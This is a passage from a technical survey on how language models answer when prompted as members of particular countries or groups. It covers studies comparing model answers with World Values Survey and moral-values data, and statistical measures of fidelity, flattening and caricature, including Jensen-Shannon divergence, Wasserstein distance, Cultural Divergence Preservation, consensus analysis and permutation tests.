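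The shifts don't measure the effect of naming a country alone. For Egypt, Wedgwood and colleagues asked the question in Arabic, named the country and compared the result with the model's default answer in English. The shift therefore includes any effect of changing the language, which alone moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on average. Subtracting this from 0.193 wouldn't give the effect of naming the country, because the two changes can move an answer in different directions.

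The remaining gap also overstates the models' error, because each model gave a single answer and respondents disagree. On the question about God, the best possible single answer for China is 1, the most common response. The Chinese mean of 2.8 is 1.8 steps higher, so even that answer leaves a gap of 0.20. To test whether a model can predict how opinion in China is divided, researchers need to collect many responses from it or ask it for the percentages directly.

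### Which countries and topics

Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest gains in countries where people's answers differ most visibly from the models' default answers. In the prediction condition, Jordan had the largest gain for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had large gains. GPT-5.4 gained 0.114 on average in the three Arabic-speaking countries but only 0.025 in the United States and 0.010 in Great Britain. Qwen's predictions for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were worse than its default answers.

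Religion was the easiest subject. GPT-5.4 broadly recovered the order of the countries by religiosity, placing the Arabic-speaking ones well above the world average and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. It did much worse on trust in institutions. It predicted far more trust among Indians than Indian respondents reported, and missed how much trust Chinese respondents reported. Models seem to be more accurate about broad contrasts that people often write about than about how citizens regard their courts or elections.

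A model made for a region did not necessarily predict the people there better. Jais, a model developed for Arabic, had an average directional alignment of −0.022 on Arabic predictions. Jais has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and Qwen has 235 billion, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about whether training on local text helps.

Research on moral values gives a less favourable picture of how models represent non-Western countries. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in March 2026, Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari compared OpenAI models with a survey of 48 countries. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, 90,802 people answered a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people for what they contribute),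 loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers weighted the answers by age and sex. They then put every question to the models ten times for each country and calculated the distance between the two sets of averages:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}(m_i-h_i)^2}$$

For each of the six values, m is the model's score and h is the human score. If a model is 0.5 too low on purity, 0.3 too high on care and right about the other four, D is the square root of 0.25 + 0.09, or 0.58. D was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity.

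Zewail and colleagues repeated the test in local languages with 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality, gave a similar result for 63 countries. These checks make it unlikely that English wording or one psychological theory explains the pattern. The sample could still explain it, because the main sample was collected online and may overrepresent educated, internationally connected people. Respondents in some countries may also agree more readily with any statement, which would look like greater moral concern on a questionnaire made up of moral statements.

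The researchers in this study write in the Argentine newspaper La Nación that they queried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and that they don't know whether newer models show the same pattern. They also describe giving the models a role by telling them to answer as an "average citizen" of each country, whereas Dolan describes a request for a prediction, an estimate of how the average person would respond. Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that these two instructions can produce answers of quite different accuracy.

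Wedgwood and colleagues found large gains in Arabic-speaking countries, while Zewail and colleagues found large errors in the Middle East. These findings can both be true because directional alignment measures improvement over the default answer, so ranking countries by improvement doesn't show how accurate the model is for each of them. For example, a model that starts 0.50 away from Jordanian respondents and 0.25 away from British ones can improve by 0.12 for Jordan and not at all for Britain, and still be much closer to Britain.

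Other comparisons find that naming a country helps more for some countries than for others. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which cultural prompts reduced bias for 71 to 81 percent of 107 countries. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models on moral questions from the WVS and a Pew survey. The best models matched the survey results closely overall, but less closely for non-Western regions than for Western ones.

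### How the prompt describes the person

Researchers can indicate the same group to a model in several ways, even for the same task. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a plain description ("a Hispanic woman") and a description with category labels (a person of race "Hispanic" and gender "female"). They introduced each persona in three ways: a direct instruction beginning "You are", an instruction to think of such a person, and a short interview in which the person had already stated their race and gender. They tested all nine combinations on five models with publicly available weights.

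On 100 OpinionQA questions, the answers of the best-performing model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.14 from those of real US groups under most prompts. Random answers would have had a distance of 0.25. The interview format lowered the distance to 0.12, but only when it stated the person's race and gender. When it gave a surname instead, the distance stayed at 0.14.

Surnames had more effect on free text. When the models wrote self-descriptions, surnames and the interview format each led to fewer stereotyped words and more varied texts. Both also nearly stopped the models from answering English prompts in another language when portraying Hispanic personas. But a surname is an ambiguous cue. Models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans for those of people living in France, and so portrayed a different group from the one the researcher intended.

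Two of the largest models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, matched the survey distributions worse than random answers did. Llama was good at identifying each group's majority opinion, but in 88 percent of cases it gave one option a probability above 0.999. It would have scored highly on a test that only checked the most common answer. Lutz and colleagues did not vary the order of the options, so some of the differences they found may depend on that order.

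Researchers who want answers from a particular language community can ask a model in English to answer as a native speaker, or ask the question in that language and translate the reply. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared these approaches using eight models, 12 languages other than English, and 600 requests for advice from an English-language forum about interpersonal problems.

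In one part of the experiment, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing from the situation and redirecting it, for example by seeking a compromise or a mediator. They chose confrontation in 34.1 percent of cases when answering the original English questions with no persona, 32.3 percent when answering in English as native speakers of other languages, and 28.8 percent when answering in those languages. The persona reduced confrontation by about a third as much as the change of language did.

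The written advice also differed. When GPT-5.5 answered as a native Korean speaker, it suggested that a user tell her boyfriend to acknowledge the effect of his behaviour instead of defending himself. When it wrote in Korean, its suggestion was softer and explained that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. Across the languages, the persona responses used warmer words but gave less practical guidance.

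Won and Hu repeated part of the test with personas who "grew up using" or "currently use" the language. All three wordings led to more confrontation than having the model answer in the language, though the size of the difference varied. They had no answers from real speakers, so they could not tell which method represents Koreans or Turks better. Writing in the target language may just cause the model to produce different patterns in its answers.

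Studies that compare models' answers with people's give little reason to rely on the prompt's language alone. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model's moral judgments in several languages with the WVS and the European Values Study. The judgments varied by language, but they did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. The model matched people best in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. In Wedgwood and colleagues' experiment, changing only the language moved three of the four models slightly away from the human answers.

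### Personal choice and social norm

A persona prompt can leave it unclear whether the model should give a person's own preference or the social norm. For example, someone in Japan may prefer to keep their shoes on in a friend's house while knowing that most people would consider this rude. A model could give either answer and be accurate about that person.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents PACT, a test built around conflicts between local norms and personal preferences. Each item describes a social situation, a person who has to act, a second person affected by the action, and the conflicting norm and preference. The model has to follow the norm or allow the preference. The norms came from existing collections of cultural knowledge, and GPT-4o wrote the preferences. Human annotators checked a sample and judged 96 percent of the preferences plausible.

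Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini often allowed personal preferences, while Mistral-7B nearly always followed the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. The country in the scenario changed the rate of norm-following by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1 point for age and 0.7 for gender. The models allowed personal preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. This could reflect real differences in how strictly people apply norms, or stereotypes about those differences.

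Borah and colleagues also surveyed people in five countries, with separate questions about personal choice and social norms. The questionnaire asked "What would you personally do if you were the actor?" and then what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. Participants agreed with one another least when the scenario took place in their own country, perhaps because people know more exceptions to the rules they live under. The models often matched the majority's choice but were poor at reproducing how divided people were, with a correlation of at most 0.24 between human and model uncertainty.

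An accurate model can look wrong if researchers confuse what people consider appropriate with what they would do themselves. Suppose that 90 percent of people in a country say it is appropriate to wait for the host before eating, but only 70 percent say they would wait. A model that reproduces the second figure will seem off by 20 percentage points if researchers compare it with the first. Surveys contain both kinds of question, so the persona prompt has to use the kind that respondents answered.

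### Placebo controls

A persona prompt that names a country may change a model's answers just because it adds words. Researchers can measure this effect with a placebo prompt, a sentence of similar length and form that has no bearing on culture, such as "Answer as if your house number is 14."

In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (2024), Mukherjee and colleagues compared the effects of cultural and irrelevant cues in prompts. They tested Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on questions where culture should matter and on questions where it should not, such as academic multiple-choice tests. The answers of every model except GPT-4 varied significantly with both kinds of cue and on both kinds of question. Much of what earlier researchers had taken for cultural adaptation could therefore have been a general sensitivity to extra words in the prompt.

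These models are now several generations old, and GPT-4's better result suggests that stronger models may be less affected. But later work found that irrelevant changes to the prompt still affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to such changes. They concluded that some published claims about models' moral preferences were untenable. Khan and colleagues' 2025 results for GPT-4o and other models also suggest that irrelevant changes still affect answers.

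Directional alignment needs a placebo, as the shift does, because a meaningless change to the prompt can bring a model closer to people by accident. For example, if a country's answers to the question about God are spread evenly from 1 to 10 and a model's default answer is 10, the baseline gap is 0.50. If an irrelevant sentence changes the model's answer to 7, the gap falls to 0.30. Directional alignment is then 0.20, although the model has used no information about the country. Models with extreme defaults are especially likely to benefit in this way.

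Wedgwood and colleagues did not test a prompt with an irrelevant cue. Random changes in the answers can't explain all of their results, since they would not put Jordan above the world average in religiosity and China below it. But the smaller average gains, such as Claude's 0.019, are hard to interpret without knowing what gain an irrelevant cue would have produced.

### Which people a persona represents

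All of these comparisons need a human population as a reference, but studies that use personas often define it vaguely. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 that used personas with language models. Of these, 27 (43 percent) targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only five targeted a population defined by geography. In their main text, 41 studies (65 percent) did not discuss whether their personas were representative, and 38 studies used artificial settings unlikely to resemble how people talk to a chatbot.

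The review covers only work that used the word "persona" in its title or abstract. Much of that work concerned chatbots with a consistent personality, for which a survey population may be irrelevant. Leaving out the population is a more serious problem in research on values. Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist that begins with the task and the population, then covers the source of the personas, how realistic the setting is and whether others can reproduce the work.

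### A protocol for testing personas

A researcher can combine these lessons with the checks on the default position in a single procedure:

1. Decide what the result is for and whom the persona represents. "Adults in Egypt in the seventh wave of the WVS" is a usable population, and "Arab users" is not. Check that the survey has enough respondents in every subgroup.

2. Choose the task that fits the purpose. To learn how a chatbot treats Egyptian users, put the country in a statement about the user. To estimate Egyptian opinion, ask for a prediction, and ask for percentages if the division of opinion matters. Use a role if the application involves role play. A result for one task should not stand in for another.

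3. Match the survey question. If respondents reported their own view, the persona must do the same, and a question about what most people consider appropriate needs its own human reference.

4. Write at least two versions of the description, and keep out of them any attitude that the survey question is meant to measure. If the description uses names, check which group the model associates with them.

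5. Separate country from language. For Egypt this means four prompts: English and Arabic, each with and without the country. Have a fluent speaker check the translation.

6. Add at least one placebo of about the same length as the persona. Run the default, placebo and persona prompts with the same answer options, in both orders, and repeat each prompt often enough to estimate a distribution. With 20 questions, the four prompts for Egypt plus a placebo in each language, two wordings, two orders and 50 runs, this comes to 24,000 responses.

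7. Calculate the shift, the baseline gap and the response gap for each question. Compare the persona's shift and directional alignment with those of the placebo. Then compare the answers for Egypt with the survey results for another country, such as Sweden. If they fit Sweden just as well, the model has probably not used what it knows about Egypt.

8. Report results by question and country before averaging them, along with refusals, the spread across wordings and the uncertainty in the human data. Publish every prompt in full.

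## Measuring how far the answers of different personas diverge

Once a model has answered as several personas, researchers can measure its fidelity by comparing its answers for a group with that group's real answers. They can measure between-group divergence by comparing its answers for one group with its answers for another. They need both measures because fidelity can be the same whether the model makes two groups too similar or too different.

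### Two groups and three models

Suppose two groups of people, A and B, answer the question about God, and a researcher again sorts the answers into low, middle and high bands of importance. Three models then answer as members of each group. This table shows total variation distances, so 0.1 means that a tenth of the answers would have to move to another band.

| | Answers for A | Answers for B | Distance between A and B | Distance from each real group |
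|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.4 | |
| Model 1 | (0.6, 0.225, 0.175) | (0.4, 0.275, 0.325) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | (0.8, 0.175, 0.025) | (0.2, 0.325, 0.475) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same fidelity, since each misses both groups by 0.1. But Model 1 flattens the difference between the groups, showing a distance of 0.2 when the distance in the human data is 0.4. Model 2 exaggerates the difference to 0.6, which makes it a caricature. Model 3 reproduces the human distance exactly but gets both groups wrong because it swaps them.

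Fidelity does put some limit on how wrong the divergence can be. Write H for the human distributions, M for the model's and d for the distance. Then

$$|d(M_A,M_B)-d(H_A,H_B)| \le d(M_A,H_A)+d(M_B,H_B)$$

With errors of 0.1 for each group, the model's distance between A and B can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and Models 1 and 2 are at the ends of that range. If the real groups were only 0.15 apart, the same errors would allow any distance from 0 to 0.35. Good fidelity therefore guarantees a realistic divergence only when the model's errors are small compared with the differences between the real groups. In practice, the errors are often larger than the differences.

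### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Many researchers use Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of total variation. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the share that P gives each option with the share that Q gives it, and averages the logarithm of the ratio over P's answers:

$$KL(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence becomes infinite if Q gives no share at all to an option that some people in P chose. This happens often with language models, which may never pick an answer that a tenth of respondents gave. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with M, the average of the two:

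$$JS(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}KL(P\|M)+\frac{1}{2}KL(Q\|M),\qquad M=\frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

In the example, M is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The KL divergence from M is 0.143 for group A and 0.129 for group B, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.136. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no option. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) gives these two properties as reasons for using it on survey answers, and adds that, unlike a chi-squared statistic, it doesn't grow with the sample size.

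*Detecting dynamical changes in time series by using the Jensen Shannon Divergence* (2017) gives an equivalent formula that makes the divergence easier to interpret. The formula uses entropy, written H, which measures how varied a set of answers is. The divergence is the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy of the separate groups. Pooling A and B gives an entropy of 1.5, and the groups average 1.364, so the difference is again 0.136. The divergence is therefore the extra variety that appears when the groups are mixed. The formula also works for more than two groups.

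Papers sometimes report different quantities under this name. The square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.369 for A and B. With natural logarithms, the divergence itself is 0.094. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which quantity they report and which logarithm base they use, since a reader could otherwise mistake 0.094 and 0.369 for results about different groups.

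A divergence of 0.136 is also hard to picture. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) relates the divergence to how many answers are enough for someone to tell whether they all came from A or all from B. If the person weighs how strongly each answer favours one group, the number that suffices is proportional to 1/JS, so halving the divergence doubles it. If they make a separate guess from each answer and go with the majority, the number is proportional to the square of 1/JS, so halving the divergence quadruples it.

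Jensen-Shannon divergence is not proportional to total variation. In Model 1, the total variation between A and B is half the human value (0.2 instead of 0.4), but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the human value (0.033 instead of 0.136). A model reported to keep "only 25 percent" of the divergence between groups can therefore keep half of the difference in percentage points.

### Answer order and Wasserstein distance

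Like total variation, Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options. If everyone in one group gives one answer to the question about God and everyone in another gives a different one, the divergence is 1, whether the answers are 5 and 6 or 1 and 10. Measuring how far apart the groups are on such a scale requires the Wasserstein distance.

With K ordered options, it is easiest to calculate from cumulative shares. F(r) is the share of one group that answers r or lower, and G(r) is the same share for the other group:

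$$W(F,G)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{r=1}^{K-1}|F(r)-G(r)|$$

Here K − 1 is the number of steps on the scale. In group A, 70 percent of people answer low and 90 percent answer low or middle. In group B, those shares are 30 and 60 percent. The differences are 0.4 and 0.3, and half their sum is 0.35.

A group C with the distribution (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) has a total variation distance of 0.4 from A, the same as B's. But C differs from A only because 40 percent of its members answer "middle" instead of "low", whereas many members of B answer "high". The Wasserstein distance from A is therefore 0.2 for C and 0.35 for B. On the ten-point scale, answers at opposite ends are 1 apart, while a 5 and a 6 are 0.11 apart.

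In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) use total variation for options without an order, such as a list of national priorities. They point out that it is the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which any two different options are equally far apart. Even on ordered scales, the Wasserstein distance counts all steps as equal, though the step from "quite happy" to "not very happy" may well matter more than the one from "very happy" to "quite happy".

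### Cultural Divergence Preservation

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a single score for flattening and caricature across many countries. For each question q, they average the answer distributions of all the countries, giving each country equal weight whatever its sample size:

$$\bar p_q=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}p_{c,q}$$

They then calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country and this average, and take the mean over all countries and questions. The result is the cultural divergence (CD):

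$$CD=\frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{c\in C}JS(p_{c,q},\bar p_q)$$

Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) compares the model's figure with the human one:

$$CDP=\frac{CD_{\text{model}}}{CD_{\text{human}}}\times 100\%$$

A result below 100 percent indicates flattening, and a result above 100 percent indicates caricature. If A and B from the worked example were countries, Model 1 would have a CDP of about 23 percent and Model 2 about 261 percent. Researchers only need to calculate the human figure once for a given set of countries, questions and answer scales, and can reuse it for every model they test.

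To check that the score behaves as intended, Chae and colleagues took the human data and moved every country towards the average or away from it:

$$p_{c,q}^{(\gamma)}=\bar p_q+\gamma\,(p_{c,q}-\bar p_q)$$

At γ = 1 the data stay as they are, and at γ = 0 every country has the same distribution. Models 1 and 2 in the worked example come from this formula, with γ at 0.5 and 1.5. On six World Values Survey questions, reducing γ to 0.8 lowered CDP to 62 percent of its original value, and reducing it to 0.4 lowered CDP to 15 percent. Raising γ to 1.5 increased CDP to 254 percent. CDP therefore varies roughly with the square of γ.

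Fidelity hardly changed in this experiment. Even at γ = 0, where all differences between countries had vanished, the average divergence from the real countries was only 0.022, compared with a median of 0.235 for real language models. A program that gave all six countries the same averaged answers would have matched each of them far better than the models did, while representing none of the differences between them. The models' errors are so much larger than the differences between countries that one can learn little about those differences from a fidelity score.

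### Four models under three kinds of prompt

Chae and colleagues then tested Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-2-13B. They used the six WVS questions for Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, and a 50-statement personality test for Argentina, Australia and India. They simulated 300 respondents for each combination of country, model and kind of prompt.

The shortest prompt described the persona only as an average human being who was born and lives in the country. An intermediate version used a character profile that a model had expanded from a one-line description of a person. The most detailed version listed about two dozen attributes, including age, job, religion, politics, personality and hobbies.

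| Prompt | Qwen3.5-27B on WVS: divergence from real countries | Qwen3.5-27B on WVS: CDP | CDP over all models and both surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% | 184–501% |
| Expanded profile | 0.123 | 61% | 44–99% |
| Detailed attributes | 0.085 | 27% | 14–59% |

Detailed personas gave the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence from real answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. They also preserved the least difference between countries in all eight, so a researcher who chose a prompt by fidelity alone would usually have picked the one that did worst on this measure. Choosing by CDP alone can also mislead. Gemma-3-4B with expanded profiles had a CDP of 99 percent on the WVS questions, almost exactly the human level, but its divergence from the real countries was 0.331, one of the worst results in the study.

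The errors are large, but the percentages exaggerate them somewhat because CDP grows with the square of the differences. If a model had stretched or shrunk every country's deviation from the average by the same factor, a CDP of 501 percent would mean differences about 2.2 times as large as the real ones, and 14 percent would mean differences a little over a third as large.

It is less clear that the models caused them. The detailed personas got their attributes from a fixed list that ignored country, so an Indian persona was as likely to be secular or devout as an Australian one. A model that answered faithfully from such profiles would show little difference between the two countries. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the flattening. The country-only prompt, by contrast, asks for an average person and repeats the same request 300 times, so the model may give nearly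 the same number each time. If it does, a measure that ignores the order of the answers would score a one-step difference between two countries as almost complete separation. Part of the caricature could then be within-group homogenization, in which a model gives members of one group more similar answers than real members give.

All four models were also fairly small, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. The study does not show how the largest commercial models would behave.

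### How much of an answer a group explains

Another measure of divergence between groups is the share of variation in answers that group membership explains. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate this share for real respondents and for models playing them. In the US General Social Survey, political views explain only about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks, but they explain up to about 67 percent in the models' answers.

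This share depends on assigning numbers to the answers, so Chen and colleagues also report Cramér's V. It measures the association between group and answer without using those numbers, which means it also works for unordered options.

The share of variation explained by group has a similar problem to CDP, because it rises when a model makes each group more uniform, even if the groups move no further apart. Suppose two equally large groups have average answers of 4 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2 inside each group. The variance between the groups is 1 and the variance within them is 4, so the group explains 1/5, or 20 percent, of the variation. If a model reproduces both averages but gives each group a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance within the groups falls to 0.25 and the share explained rises to 80 percent. A researcher who reports only the 80 percent would wrongly conclude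 that the model exaggerates the distance between the groups, when it actually understates the disagreement inside them.

Variation within each group is worth reporting separately. Williams and colleagues measure it by dividing the variance of a group's answers by the square of the scale's range, which makes questions with different scales comparable.

### Direction

CDP measures only the size of the differences between countries, so Model 3, which swaps A and B, has a CDP of 100 percent. On real data, a model could swap Jordan's high religiosity with China's low religiosity without changing the score.

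Chae and colleagues mention two possible remedies: a distance that respects answer order, such as Wasserstein, or a comparison of how the countries rank. Putting Wasserstein distance into the CDP formula wouldn't be enough, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so swapping the labels leaves the total unchanged. Ranking solves the problem. The researcher orders the countries by their average answer, once for people and once for the model, and correlates the two orders.

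With many groups, researchers can also check whether the model separates the right ones. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) correlates the distances between human subgroups with the distances between the model's versions of them. The correlation is high if groups that disagree strongly in reality also disagree strongly in the model. Even this correlation misses a complete reversal. If three countries average 2, 5 and 9 and a model gives them 9, 6 and 2, the distance between every pair is correct but the order is reversed. Researchers therefore need to compare the rankings as well.

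MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) describes a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in which researchers asked eight models the same questions about each of 170 countries. The questions covered nine domains, such as religion, food and currency. The researchers then built a network linking countries with similar answers. The effective rank measures how many distinct patterns the network contains, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries have in common. Answers about religion form a few patterns that divide the world into blocks, while answers about currency form many patterns with little overlap.

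All eight models treated food like currency, as if neighbouring countries' cuisines had nothing in common. This kind of error would be hard to find by comparing countries two at a time. However, the human baseline came from a survey of 80 people who ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary, so it reflects their beliefs rather than records of what people eat.

### Correlations between questions

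All the measures so far treat each question separately, even if researchers average the results. Suppose half of a population supports only policy A and the other half supports only policy B. A model that decides each answer by a separate coin toss gets both percentages right. But a quarter of its simulated people support both policies and another quarter support neither, although the population contains no such people.

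Williams and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the correlations between people's opinions. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. One version of the small model Phi-3 received persona prompts. The other, OpinionGPT, is a set of Phi-3 variants trained on Reddit forums for particular groups, such as AskAGerman. Each version answered every question 500 times.

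For questions with ordered answers, the researchers calculated each group's average answer, then correlated these averages across groups for every pair of questions. For example, a positive correlation between the importance of family and respect for authority means that groups that value family more also tend to want more respect for authority. The researchers did this for people and for a model, and the final score is the correlation between the two resulting lists of correlations.

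| | Individual questions | Questions grouped into 12 topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human data with the group averages shuffled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two random halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The bottom two rows show the scores expected from shuffled data, which has no structure, and from a nearly perfect match. Both versions of the model scored much closer to the shuffled data. OpinionGPT did worse than persona prompting here, although it had come closer to the answer distributions of eight of the ten groups. Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate version for each group may let the versions drift apart, whereas persona prompting uses one model for every group.

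Each correlation in this test is calculated from the averages of only ten groups, and the groups overlap, since many of the women are also German or conservative. The model also answered each question in isolation, so the researchers could not check whether a single simulated person held a believable set of opinions. They note that having the model answer the whole questionnaire as one person, with its earlier answers in context, would allow this check.

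### Whether a group shares one set of answers

An average answer can misrepresent a country where two camps hold opposite views. Cultural consensus theory tests whether the members of a group share one set of answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced the method in anthropology in 1986, and *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies it to language models.

The method correlates every respondent's answers with every other respondent's over a set of questions, producing a table of how much each pair agrees. Eigendecomposition then breaks the table into independent patterns and shows how much of the agreement each one explains. If the strongest pattern explains most of it, the respondents seem to share one answer key, and if several patterns are about equally strong, they don't. Respondents who fit the strongest pattern well get a high "competence" score. The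 consensus answer to each question is an average of the respondents' answers, weighted by competence.

Pothugunta and Lalor compared people in ten countries with panels of language models on 12 subjects. Each country's panel had 60 members, one for each combination of ten models and six prompts. They recorded how often the models' consensus answer matched the human consensus after rounding, and whether the strongest pattern explained more of the agreement among models than among people.

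On corruption, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on 80 percent of questions in ethnically diverse countries and 88 percent in more homogeneous ones, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. The strongest pattern explained a larger share of the models' answers than of people's, by 0.23 in the diverse countries and 0.12 in the homogeneous ones. On science and technology, the models again agreed more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on only 36 and 48 percent of questions, respectively. On hardship, such as how often a family had gone without food or medicine, people in the homogeneous countries gave similar answers, while the models had no clear consensus.

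The method limits what these results mean in two ways. The competence score measures agreement with the majority, so a well-informed member of a minority scores low. The panel also consists of different models, not simulated citizens, so strong agreement within it shows that many models describe Peru in the same way, but not that any one of them would give the same answers as every Peruvian.

### Sampling noise and small groups

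Random variation makes groups look further apart than they are. Two samples from the same population almost never have identical distributions, and a distance can't be negative, so the errors don't cancel out. For two samples of n answers each to a question with K options, the expected Jensen-Shannon divergence is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{4n\ln 2}$$

as long as no option is very rare. With ten options and 100 answers per group, this comes to 0.032, even though the true divergence is 0. With 1,000 answers per group it falls to 0.003.

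Flattening is therefore easy to underestimate. In the personality test, the detailed personas for Qwen3.5-27B had a cultural divergence of about 0.0014, compared with 0.0047 for people. When Chae and colleagues resampled their data, the gap between people and the model shrank by 0.0012 on average, mostly because resampling added noise to the smaller simulated samples. Much of the model's small divergence was probably already noise, so the true flattening was stronger than the reported 31 percent suggests.

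The same bias makes a model appear to caricature groups when its sample is small and the human sample is large. A simple precaution is to draw equally large samples from both before comparing them. Small subgroups in the survey itself can also be misleading. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) shows two subgroups from the European Social Survey in which a sample of respondents gave a noticeably different distribution from the full data. A model trained or judged on such a sample can score well and still be wrong about the group.

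Bootstrapping measures this uncertainty. The researcher randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the original respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once. Recalculating the distance for thousands of such samples shows how much it varies. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* resamples the human answers as well as the model's, since both are estimates. Chae and colleagues resample whole respondents, which keeps each person's answers together. Detailed personas reduced the differences between countries by more than the uncertainty in seven of the eight combinations of model and survey. The exception was Llama-2-13B on the personality test.

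### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether two groups differ more than chance would explain. Suppose a model has answered 200 times as an Egyptian and 200 times as an American. The researcher shuffles the country labels across all 400 answers 10,000 times and recalculates the distance between the two groups after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a distance at least as large as the original, so 100 such shuffles would give a p-value of 0.01.

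The test also works for more complicated comparisons. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tests whether 12 language models vary less in their medical values than 25 physicians do. It computes the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between members within each group, and the two averages differ by 0.0137. It then randomly shuffles the "model" and "physician" labels among the 37 decision-makers 10,000 times, and 69 percent of the shuffles produce a difference at least that large. The test therefore provides no evidence that the models vary less, though with so few members it could easily miss a moderate difference.

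Very small groups can make a significant result impossible. With three people in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six. Even if one group answers 1, 2 and 3 and the other 8, 9 and 10, the original division and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

Researchers also have to choose the right units to shuffle. Fifty runs of one persona prompt share any quirk of its wording, so treating them as 50 independent people makes chance differences look reliable. If the experiment uses many wordings or personas, it is safer to keep all the answers from each wording or persona together when shuffling.

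Testing many questions also creates false positives, since about five in a hundred will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Pothugunta and Lalor compared diverse and homogeneous countries on how often the models' consensus matched the human one. Three of the 12 subjects had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

A significant result shows that the personas' answers differ, but not that they differ as much as real people's do or that culture is the reason. The placebo prompts are therefore still necessary.

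### Which measure for which question

These measures all apply to a model's answers. Measuring distances between its hidden states, the numbers that represent text inside the model, requires separate methods.

| Research question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How close are the model's answers for a group to the real ones? | Wasserstein distance for ordered options; total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence for unordered ones |
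| Does naming the group bring the model closer to it? | Directional alignment, compared with a placebo |
| Does the model flatten or caricature the differences between groups? | CDP, with the variation inside each group reported separately |
| Does it put the groups in the right order? | Rank correlation of the groups' average answers |
| Does it separate the groups that really disagree? | Correlation between human and model distances for all pairs |
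| How strongly does group membership predict an answer? | Share of variation explained, or Cramér's V for unordered options |
| Do opinions go together as they do among people? | Correlations between questions, with shuffled and split human data for comparison |
| Does the group share one set of answers? | Cultural consensus theory |
| Could chance explain the difference between two personas? | Permutation test |
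| How uncertain is the size of the difference? | Bootstrap interval that resamples both people and model |

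## How models erase or exaggerate differences between real groups

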